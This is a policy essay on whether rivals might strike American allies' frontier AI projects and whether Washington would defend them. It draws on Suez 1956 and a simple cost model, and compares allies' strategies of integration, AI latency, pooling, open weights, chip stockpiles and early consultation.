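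*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND, an American policy institute, concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They think the pressure to attack depends on how large a shift in power a state expects, how well an attack would work, how much the state would lose by attacking, and whether it thinks conflict is coming anyway. Clark (2025), in issue 430 of the AI research newsletter *Import AI*, quotes their view that war is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages.

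Delaney later put numbers on the dispute in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, giving a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect that, Delaney gives a 60 per cent chance that it would attack American AI effectively enough to delay it by six months or more. If that happened, there is a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 per cent chance that all of this would happen. Leaving out the American response gives a 42 per cent chance of an effective attack, which is high for something many of the critics consider far-fetched, although it includes hacking as well as bombing. These are one person's guesses, and they apply to an American project.

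### How the dispute changes when the target is an ally

Some reasons to expect restraint are weaker when the project belongs to an ally. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, another essay from RAND, says the threat behind MAIM is not credible because neither superpower could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. An ally might have only two or three important sites, which a few dozen conventional missiles could badly damage.

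Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research, though they add that leaders did risk nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. Most American allies have no nuclear weapons, so if fear of nuclear retaliation kept China or Russia from bombing a data centre in Germany or South Korea, it would be fear of American retaliation. The likelihood of a strike therefore depends largely on whether the rival believes the patron would respond.

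The motive, however, is usually weaker. As long as American laboratories are ahead, China would gain little by destroying a slower project in France, since the project it has most to fear would still be running in the United States. Burdette and Demelash also think that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The United States is the country most likely to hold such a monopoly, and it could hold an ally back by withholding export licences rather than attacking.

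The motive would be much stronger in two situations. The first is if the United States and China had both slowed down, because an ally that kept going might then have the most dangerous project in the world. The second is if a rival had no strong AI programme of its own to fall back on. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia could prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting other countries' work or stealing their models. For a project in Poland or Finland, Russia may be a greater worry than China.

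### From refusing support to accepting an attack

Even if a rival would strike, a patron's willingness to undercut a project doesn't show that it would let somebody attack it. The argument also needs the premise that a patron that wants a project to fail will accept a rival's use of force to make it fail.

Suez is evidence against the idea that a patron would abandon an ally's AI project. Eisenhower was willing to stop his allies' operation himself, but he turned down Soviet help in doing so. General Gruenther also promised retaliation for any Soviet attack on London or Paris while Britain was still waiting for its loan.

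Eisenhower's reasons would also apply to AI. If China could bomb an ally's AI laboratory without an American response, other allies would wonder which of their own sites the American security guarantee covered. China might also use force again for a purpose that Washington found less acceptable.

Suez does not settle whether a patron would abandon an ally's AI project, because the two cases differ in ways that make American support more likely in some respects and less likely in others. The project would be on the ally's own soil, so a missile strike on a data centre outside Munich would be an attack on Germany. This should make an American response more likely than if Soviet aircraft had attacked British troops at Port Said.

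Sabotage of an AI project is harder to tell from an accident than a rocket attack on London would have been, because engineers may spend months wondering why a model has turned out badly. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could make an attack even harder to trace by imitating another country's coding style and methods. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can work without attribution, because developers will fear sabotage whether or not they can name the saboteur. But the uncertainty is bad for the ally, because a patron that could hardly ignore a rocket attack could easily say that the evidence about a failed training run is inconclusive.

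A patron may also benefit from an attack on its ally's AI project. A Soviet attack on Britain in 1956 would have been a disaster for the United States, which had bombers there. By contrast, if Chinese hackers ruined an allied AI project that Washington disliked, the United States would get the result it wanted without having to act or quarrel with the ally. American officials might privately welcome the outcome even if the hacking angered them.

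### A simple model of the decision

A small model shows how these differences pull against one another. Suppose that a rival has struck an ally's project, or is about to, and that the patron must decide whether to defend it, meaning to threaten or carry out retaliation. The patron defends if

V + R > p × C

V is the value to the patron of keeping the project going, and it is negative if the patron would rather see it end. R is the value of upholding its guarantee, which includes what other allies and rivals would learn from its choice. The added chance of war if the patron defends the project rather than standing aside is p, and C is the harm from that war.

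These numbers are invented and the units are arbitrary. Let V be −20, R be 60 and C be 1,000. The left side is then 40. If defending adds a 2 per cent chance of war, the expected cost is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, and the patron defends a project it dislikes. If the added chance is 5 per cent, the expected cost is 50, and the patron does not defend it. The break-even point is 4 per cent.

Nobody can measure the chance of war this precisely. When the CIA called an all-out Soviet attack on Britain or France "highly unlikely" in 1956, it would have been hard to say whether that meant 2 per cent or 5. A president could therefore accept every other number in the model and still decide either to back the ally or to abandon it.

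Standing aside can also lead to war, so p has to be the chance of war if the patron defends the project minus the chance if it stands aside. Suppose defending carries a 5 per cent chance of war, and standing aside carries a 2 per cent chance because the rival becomes bolder and attacks something else. Then p is 3 per cent, the expected loss is 30, and the patron defends the project. Believers in extended deterrence often argue that standing aside is more likely to lead to war than defending, which would make p negative.

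The table applies the model to several kinds of strike, with C at 1,000 throughout.

| Strike (all numbers invented) | V | R | V + R | Patron defends if the added chance of war is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing of the ally's own data centre | −20 | 60 | 40 | 4% |
| Covert sabotage that nobody can trace | −20 | 10 | −10 | Never, unless defending makes war less likely |
| Sabotage that investigators publicly trace to the rival | −20 | 45 | 25 | 2.5% |
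| Bombing of an allied site that also holds an American company's computers | +30 | 60 | 90 | 9% |

### Bombing

An open attack publicly tests the patron's guarantee, so R is large, and deaths would make it larger. If the missiles killed two hundred technicians and this raised R from 60 to 100, the patron would accept up to an 8 per cent added chance of war instead of 4 per cent.

This makes it hard for an ally to decide where to build. Delaney lists remote sites among the policies that would suit people who prefer mutual sabotage to an American race, because an attack there would kill fewer people and be less likely to escalate. But a remote site could also make it easier for Washington not to respond to an attack on an ally's project.

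The patron could answer a missile strike without going to war, by imposing sanctions, launching a cyberattack on the rival's own AI projects or sending air defences to the ally. If a limited response added only a 1 per cent chance of war, the expected loss would be 10, well below the 40 on the other side. The American representative at the NATO Council wanted to keep this freedom in November 1956, when he resisted promising atomic retaliation for every attack. A limited response seems the most likely result of such a strike, although an ally that had lost its data centre might still call it abandonment.

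### Covert sabotage

Sabotage fits the argument from Suez much better. If nobody outside a few intelligence agencies knows what happened, the patron loses little reputation by doing nothing. In the table, R falls to 10, which is too small to outweigh the patron's dislike of the project, so responding would not be worthwhile even if it were completely safe.

The patron could go further than doing nothing by withholding a warning. American intelligence might learn of a planned attack on an allied laboratory and not tell the ally, which would probably never find out. Governments already treat cyberattacks as a normal part of their rivalry, as Delaney notes, so a rival would break far fewer rules by spoiling a training run than by firing a missile.

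If investigators showed publicly and convincingly that China had ruined the project, other allies would be watching, and R might rise to 45. A reprisal in kind would probably carry less risk of war than a reply to a bombing, perhaps 1 per cent. At those values the patron would respond. An ally that could trace an attack and publish the evidence would therefore be more likely to get American help than one that could only report that its model was disappointing.

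### An allied site with American computers

In the last case, an American company trains its own models in the same buildings as the ally's project. The patron still values the ally's project at −20, but it values the American computers at 50, so V is +30. It would now defend the site even if doing so added a 5 per cent chance of war, though it would not have defended the ally's own data centre.

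American staff would have some of the same effect as the Berlin garrison that Lloyd described to the House of Commons. They could not stop a missile, but a rival would know that firing one would probably kill Americans.

This protection has limits. The rival might see the site as part of the American AI effort and have a stronger motive to attack it. The company could also move its most important work home, which would remove the 50. The protection covers the buildings much better than the software. Hackers could corrupt the ally's training run without touching the American machines in the next hall, and the patron would then face the case of untraceable sabotage again, where V is −20 and R is 10.

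### Stopping the project before a strike

The model has so far left out the option Washington would probably like best, which is to make the ally stop before anyone attacks. Eisenhower missed that chance in 1956 because Eden hid the plan until Israel had invaded. A frontier AI project would be harder to hide because it takes years and needs large data centres and many chips that the US Commerce Department may have to license.

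Suppose that the bad feeling from forcing a halt counts as a loss of 25 for the patron, again an invented number. The patron loses a project it did not want, runs no added risk of war and keeps the 60 it gains from an unbroken guarantee. It ends up 35 better off than if it stood aside during a bombing. Defending the project would leave it only 20 better off at a 2 per cent added chance of war, and 10 worse off at 5 per cent. So a patron that dislikes the project does best to stop it early. If the site also held the American computers, defending it at 2 per cent would be worth 70, and the patron would have no reason to force a halt.

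Washington might still be too late, because a chip cutoff could take a year or more to hurt an ally that had already received its deliveries. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion would take months or years, but Abecassis reports that others find a much faster one plausible. A rival that believed it had only weeks would not wait for American export controls to work, and Washington would have to decide whether to defend the project after all.

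A rival with more time could exploit the American preference for a halt by threatening the ally's data centre. In 1956 the CIA thought that Bulganin's letters had hurried Britain towards the ceasefire that Eisenhower wanted, though it probably exaggerated their effect. A Chinese threat against an allied AI project might work in a similar way, by persuading American officials that a dispute with the ally over chip licences was safer than a test of the guarantee. The United States would then stop the project itself, and China would not have to attack anything.

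## How allies can reduce their exposure to a patron's pressure

An ally that fears losing its AI project to American pressure can prepare for that pressure. After 1956, Britain and France both tried to make themselves less vulnerable, but in nearly opposite ways.

### What Britain and France did after Suez

In March 1957, three months after the last British soldiers left Egypt, Eisenhower met Macmillan in Bermuda and offered Britain 60 Thor missiles, which could reach Moscow from English bases. British crews would operate them, but the warheads stayed under American control, so neither government could fire them alone. In July 1958 the two countries agreed to share nuclear weapons designs, something American law had largely forbidden since 1946.

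Suez probably affected the timing of the nuclear agreement between Britain and the United States more than its content. Stephens describes Macmillan's move towards Washington as his response to Eisenhower's ruthlessness, and Suez did give both men a reason to make up quickly. But British governments had wanted to restore nuclear cooperation ever since it ended, and the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957 made Americans keener to pool research with allies. When Congress changed the law, it allowed the fullest sharing only with allies that had already made substantial progress on nuclear weapons. Britain qualified because it had tested its own atomic and hydrogen bombs.

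The partnership left Britain dependent in a new way. In 1960 Britain cancelled its own long-range missile, Blue Streak, and planned to buy the American Skybolt. President John F. Kennedy's administration cancelled Skybolt in 1962, and Macmillan had to ask for Polaris submarine missiles instead, which he got only because Kennedy agreed.

France relied more on itself and its neighbours. Suez helped French leaders finish a European project they had already begun. Stephens calls building Europe as a counterweight to the United States the French response to Suez, but France, West Germany and four other countries had agreed to explore a common market in June 1955, and they opened formal negotiations a month before Nasser nationalised the canal company. Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, was visiting Paris on 6 November 1956, the day Eden telephoned to say that Britain was halting its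 attack. Pineau later recalled Adenauer telling Mollet that Europe would be France's revenge. The six countries signed the Treaty of Rome the following March.

Pierre Mendès France's government secretly approved preparatory work on a French nuclear bomb in December 1954. Guy Mollet was wary of the idea when he became prime minister in early 1956, but he backed it after Suez, and France tested its first nuclear weapon in 1960.

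France still needed some American technology. In the mid-1960s the United States refused to license powerful computers for France's nuclear weapons laboratories. Partly for that reason, France launched a national computer programme, the Plan Calcul, in 1966. The refusal did not stop the weapons project, and France tested a hydrogen bomb in 1968. But the Plan Calcul's main company never caught up with IBM, and in the 1970s it merged with a firm part-owned by Honeywell, another American company.

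Most current proposals for America's allies borrow from both countries' approaches. They are hard to compare because a plan that reduces what Washington can withhold may also make a rival more likely to strike, or make Washington less willing to defend the ally. The proposals mainly cover access to AI and contain little about strikes, so the judgements below about strikes and defence are inferences.

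### Integration with the American supply chain

*Forging a Pax Silica*, by Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes the best case for staying close to the United States. Leicht argues that neither shared values nor strategic logic has protected alliances from volatile politics, and he would rather base them on mutual need. Allies would supply things like chipmaking equipment, critical minerals and advanced manufacturing, and receive American AI in return, so a cutoff would hurt both sides.

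In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Leicht said an ally could host data centres for an American laboratory in return for a promise to sell its models there on the same terms as in the United States. The laboratory would then have a reason to lobby against any later attempt by the American government to cut that country off. Leicht prefers deals with companies to deals with Washington. He said American negotiators had brought an unrelated dispute about food standards into a technology agreement with Britain.

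An ally's best offer to a laboratory may be to build capacity quickly. Leicht thinks a gigawatt within one or two years would be attractive. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calculated that a one-year delay would cost an American data centre more than a doubling of electricity prices would.

The arrangement has two weaknesses. The United States is trying to bring home some of the industries it wants from its allies, and Leicht accepts that allies may fear losing access once it succeeds. Companies may also be unable to resist a government that cites national security. His interviewer, Tom Reed, mentioned a Wired report that the June 2026 cutoff was partly a reaction to Anthropic giving Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that American officials alleged had ties to China. Leicht replied that such deals are meant to stop Washington from favouring American customers, and that Americans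 had lost Fable too. This is a fair answer about markets, but it implies that the deals offer less protection in a security crisis.

Under integration, Washington can still withhold everything it could before, but it loses more by doing so. With American computers and staff on its soil, the ally would probably be better protected, though its data centres might also become more attractive targets. The ally would give up its own frontier project, at least for now, which removes the main cause of a quarrel with Washington.

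Chatham House, a British policy institute, warns that a country that aligns itself with one superpower relies on it to stay willing and able to provide access. It advises such countries to write down what each side owes and when either may suspend the arrangement. Macmillan might have wanted such terms before he cancelled Britain's Blue Streak missile in 1960 and chose the American Skybolt, which the United States cancelled in 1962.

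### AI latency

Ward-Jackson and McBride want Europe to be able to build a "good enough" model quickly if it loses access to the best ones. They call this AI latency, by analogy with countries that could make nuclear weapons fairly fast but have chosen not to. Their main example is Japan, which has a large civilian nuclear industry and a stock of separated plutonium but no nuclear weapons.

Ward-Jackson and McBride's plan would start with a group of willing countries, each with a laboratory or company that can adapt open-weight models. These countries would share datasets and computing power, train specialists and practise switching government services from one supplier's model to another's. They would also agree in advance on what counts as an emergency, such as sudden export restrictions, because they might otherwise argue while their services failed. Ward-Jackson and McBride compare the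 agreement to NATO's Article 5. Singapore already runs roughly the kind of programme each country would need, SEA-LION, which adapts models from Meta and China's Alibaba for local use.

A latent AI programme would make a cutoff like the one in June 2026 much less frightening. It would also be fairly cheap, because its engineers would do useful work in normal times. But it would be harder to maintain than Japan's latent nuclear capability. Japan's plutonium will still be usable in decades, whereas chips become outdated within years and engineers have to keep learning. Staying only a few months from a useful model would therefore require constant spending.

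A deeper objection, which Leicht raises in *The Moonshot* (2026), is that a model some months behind the best is least useful in the situation that would justify building it. Allies can buy frontier models if Washington shares them freely, and a weaker model will not help much if Washington withholds them because they bring decisive advantages. Leicht is probably right about military power but too dismissive of hospitals and tax offices, which could manage for a long time with last year's model.

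A rival would have little reason to strike a programme that stays behind the frontier. The danger would rise if the ally activated the programme and tried to catch up quickly. Rivals would see new data centres and emergency budgets, and might have to guess how far the ally meant to go. If Washington had caused the emergency by cutting the ally off, the ally would be alarming its rivals when relations with its protector were at their worst.

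### Pooling among middle powers

No single ally can match American spending. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 per cent. Many proposals would therefore have middle powers, such as Japan, South Korea, Canada and the larger European states, pool their resources. McElroy (2026), in *As Trump's America goes it alone on AI*, linked Carney's visit to Europe that September to this idea. CFG's *AI Preparedness* proposes a "CERN for AI", modelled on the European physics laboratory, in which governments would jointly run enough computers to train their own models.

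Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) makes the most detailed case for how allies can reduce their exposure. It recommends "modular sovereignty", in which countries share the expensive parts of AI development, such as large training runs and computing centres, but each controls how it uses the results. It also recommends concentrating on AI for factories, power grids, hospitals and transport, where American companies are less entrenched and governments care who controls the system.

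Its most practical idea is to use money that governments already spend. Public authorities in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. By comparison, the EU and its members have offered up to €10 billion for a new set of AI data centres. If governments committed even 1 per cent of their purchasing to shared AI systems, suppliers could count on €20 billion a year. The first joint venture could be Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI for robots, which has 44 corporate and other backers.

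Brookings expects Washington to push back, perhaps by attaching conditions to chip licences or using its security relationships to discourage countries from joining. In its draft letter on Pax Silica, the State Department also objected to "duplicative initiatives" without naming China. Brookings points out that this wording could cover a club of American allies with no link to Beijing.

A coalition can also break up under pressure, as it did in 1956, when France stopped fighting because Britain did. Suppose a project needs all five of its member governments, and each has a 90 per cent chance of refusing an attractive American offer to leave. If they decide independently, the chance that all five stay is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent.

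In *Moonshot*, Leicht estimates that allies pooling their resources to build a true frontier model would need $500 billion over four years, including $275–300 billion for about three million advanced chips and the data centres to hold them. He sets aside another $80 billion for measures to keep voters' support, such as subsidised electricity. To discourage defection, members would contribute most of their money at the start and could not get it back.

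If Washington blocked the chips, the coalition would stop supplying the machines and materials that Nvidia's suppliers need. Leicht calls this a "coercion shield" and hopes that Nvidia would persuade the American government to back down. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, partly because they need American protection. He also thinks the whole project is unlikely to happen and says allies should try integration first.

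Ward-Jackson replied in *The Future's Not Set* that allies should form the coalition but use it to bargain for access to American models. Bargaining would cost far less than building a model, and the coalition could still build one later if bargaining failed. He admits that ASML alone has given the Netherlands little leverage, since Washington can retaliate over security, finance or trade. Caixin Global's *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026) argues that ASML will give Europe lasting leverage only if the whole EU uses it together. Brookings opposes using such positions as threats, because that would invite the confrontation allies hope to avoid. Its argument is more persuasive in normal times, but allies would have much less to lose by making threats if Washington had already cut off their chips.

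The modest and ambitious versions of pooling carry very different risks of attack. China would gain little from bombing a centre that trains warehouse robots. A $500 billion attempt to reach the frontier would alarm both Beijing and Washington. Spreading the project across several countries would make it harder to destroy, and an attack might trigger American security guarantees to several countries at once. But the project's purpose would be to escape American control, so Washington would have less reason to protect it from covert sabotage.

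### Mistral as a test

A country can also support one domestic company. Mistral, based in Paris, for example, released the weights of its Large 4 model in October 2026. It trained the model in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026).

Mistral's Large 4 was respectable but behind the frontier. The final version scored 41 per cent on a test of coding agents, against 60.9 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*. In blind comparisons that Mistral published, graders preferred code from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4's in 78 per cent of cases. An earlier preview was the top-ranked model from outside the United States and China but trailed several Chinese open models,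 as Downing (2026) reported in *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. Three more weeks of training closed most of that gap in coding.

Mistral's vice president of science, Pierre Stock, told Nolan that customers in finance and manufacturing worry about losing access to closed models. Once a company has published a model's weights, he said, "it's impossible to cut off access". That is true of the published model, but a patron could still cut off what the company needs to make the next one. In March 2026 Mistral borrowed $830 million to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips (Laurent 2026, *Mistral réunit 722 millions d'euros pour financer l'achat de 13 800 GPU*). According to Brookings, the company also increasingly relies on Microsoft for financing and customers.

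In September 2026, Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* announced a €3 billion funding round led by South Korea's Samsung. Nvidia and several American funds also invested. These American investors might lobby for Mistral in Washington, though their stakes are small compared with the value of a data centre full of American computers.

Publishing the weights also gives a rival less reason to strike. China can download Large 4, so it need not fear that only France will have it, and bombing Mistral's data centre would not erase the copies. But Washington might object more strongly as Mistral's models improved. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that an open model four months behind the frontier would give American officials only that long to prepare before everyone, including terrorists, had the same dangerous abilities. Such a model would also undercut American companies.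 An open-weight developer therefore protects its users from a cutoff better than other developers do, but if it succeeds it may also annoy the patron more than they would.

Unlike most allies, France has its own nuclear weapons, so a rival planning to bomb a French data centre would have to consider how France might respond, as well as the United States. But nuclear weapons would do little to deter covert sabotage.

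### How the strategies compare

| Strategy | What Washington could still withhold | A rival's reason to strike | American willingness to defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | Models and chips, at a higher cost to itself | Higher at sites used by American laboratories | Higher |
| AI latency | New chips and the best models | Low until the ally activates it | Little changed |
| Pooled industrial AI | New chips, and security favours to individual members | Low | Little changed, unless Washington sees the pool as disloyal |
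| Pooled frontier project | Millions of chips and early coding assistance | High as it nears the frontier | Uncertain: several guarantees at stake, but Washington dislikes the aim |
| Open-weight developer | New chips, but not published models | Low while it is behind, and lower because rivals have the weights | Lower if it gives dangerous abilities to everyone |

No strategy does well in all three respects. Integration offers the most protection and the least independence. A pooled frontier project could eventually end its members' dependence on American models, but they would be most exposed while building it, because they would still need American chips and would already have frightened a rival. The cheaper plans avoid this danger mainly because they do not aim for the frontier. An ally that gets close to the frontier on its own can take some hope from 1958, when Britain's bomb programme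 helped persuade Congress to share American designs. But Washington did not see the British bomb as a threat to its own position, and it might see an ally's superintelligence as one.

### Stocks of chips and model weights

France obtained an IMF loan before it invaded Egypt. This suggests that allies can protect themselves by securing what a patron might withhold before they give the patron a reason to withhold it. Brookings recommends that middle powers jointly buy and stockpile advanced chips and keep open-weight models ready as a fallback.

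Model weights are easy to store. A trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter takes up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. An ally could keep copies of every good open model at almost no cost.

Chips are expensive, and how many an ally needs to stockpile depends on what it will use them for. If Mistral's 13,800 new chips perform like those it used to train Large 4, the company could repeat that training run about 20 times a year. That is plenty for an ally that wants to adapt and maintain its own models. But Leicht's frontier plan requires three million chips. Mistral's 13,800 are less than 0.5 per cent of that number, and the 27,500 newer chips that Noetra plans to use are less than 1 per cent. Chips are also so scarce that an ally would struggle to buy three million without Washington noticing.

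A stockpile of chips cannot replace a continuing supply, because the chips fall behind as competitors buy better ones. An ally also cannot stockpile access to the best American coding agents, which Leicht says already do much of the work in a frontier laboratory. The ally would also need people who know the leading laboratories' secret techniques, and Leicht thinks hiring them will become less useful as those laboratories divide their knowledge among staff.

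A very large stock could even make a crisis more dangerous. If Washington could no longer stop a project by refusing chip licences, it might threaten the security relationship instead, as it did over South Korea's plutonium plant. A rival that had hoped Washington would stop the project might decide to stop it itself. Stocks are safest when they are large enough to keep public services running through a cutoff but too small to support a race.

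### Consulting early

The easiest measure is to consult Washington before starting the project. Britain and France attacked Egypt in 1956 without doing so, and American pressure helped force them to withdraw. Three NATO foreign ministers had begun a report on cooperation within the alliance before Nasser nationalised the canal company. In the report, which NATO adopted that December, they recommended that members consult one another before settling on firm policies that significantly affect the alliance.

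An ally could consult the United States without creating a new institution or a chip reserve. It could tell American officials what it planned to train and how it would guard the weights. In return, it could ask whether the United States would treat sabotage of the project as an attack, and what evidence American officials would want. The two governments could also agree on when Washington might suspend chip deliveries and how much warning it would give. If the ally accepted American inspectors, Washington would have less reason to fear the project. A rival might then believe American reassurances about the project, or it might conclude that the project was effectively American.

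An ally that consults Washington before starting a frontier AI project gives up some independence. It may be refused, or allowed to go ahead only if it stays a year behind American laboratories. Washington could also pass the plans to American competitors, or tighten export licences before the ally had its chips. Eden had similar reasons for not telling Washington about his plans for Suez, and Israel avoided any chance of a veto by bombing the Osirak reactor without notice. But a frontier project takes years, not an afternoon like a raid, and an ally could hardly keep it hidden that long.

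An ally should therefore build some latent capacity, so that a refusal would not leave it helpless, and then ask for Washington's support before committing most of its money. If Washington refused at that stage, the ally would have to give up its plan and might be embarrassed. Eden's government, by contrast, learned the consequences of defying Washington only after its troops had landed.
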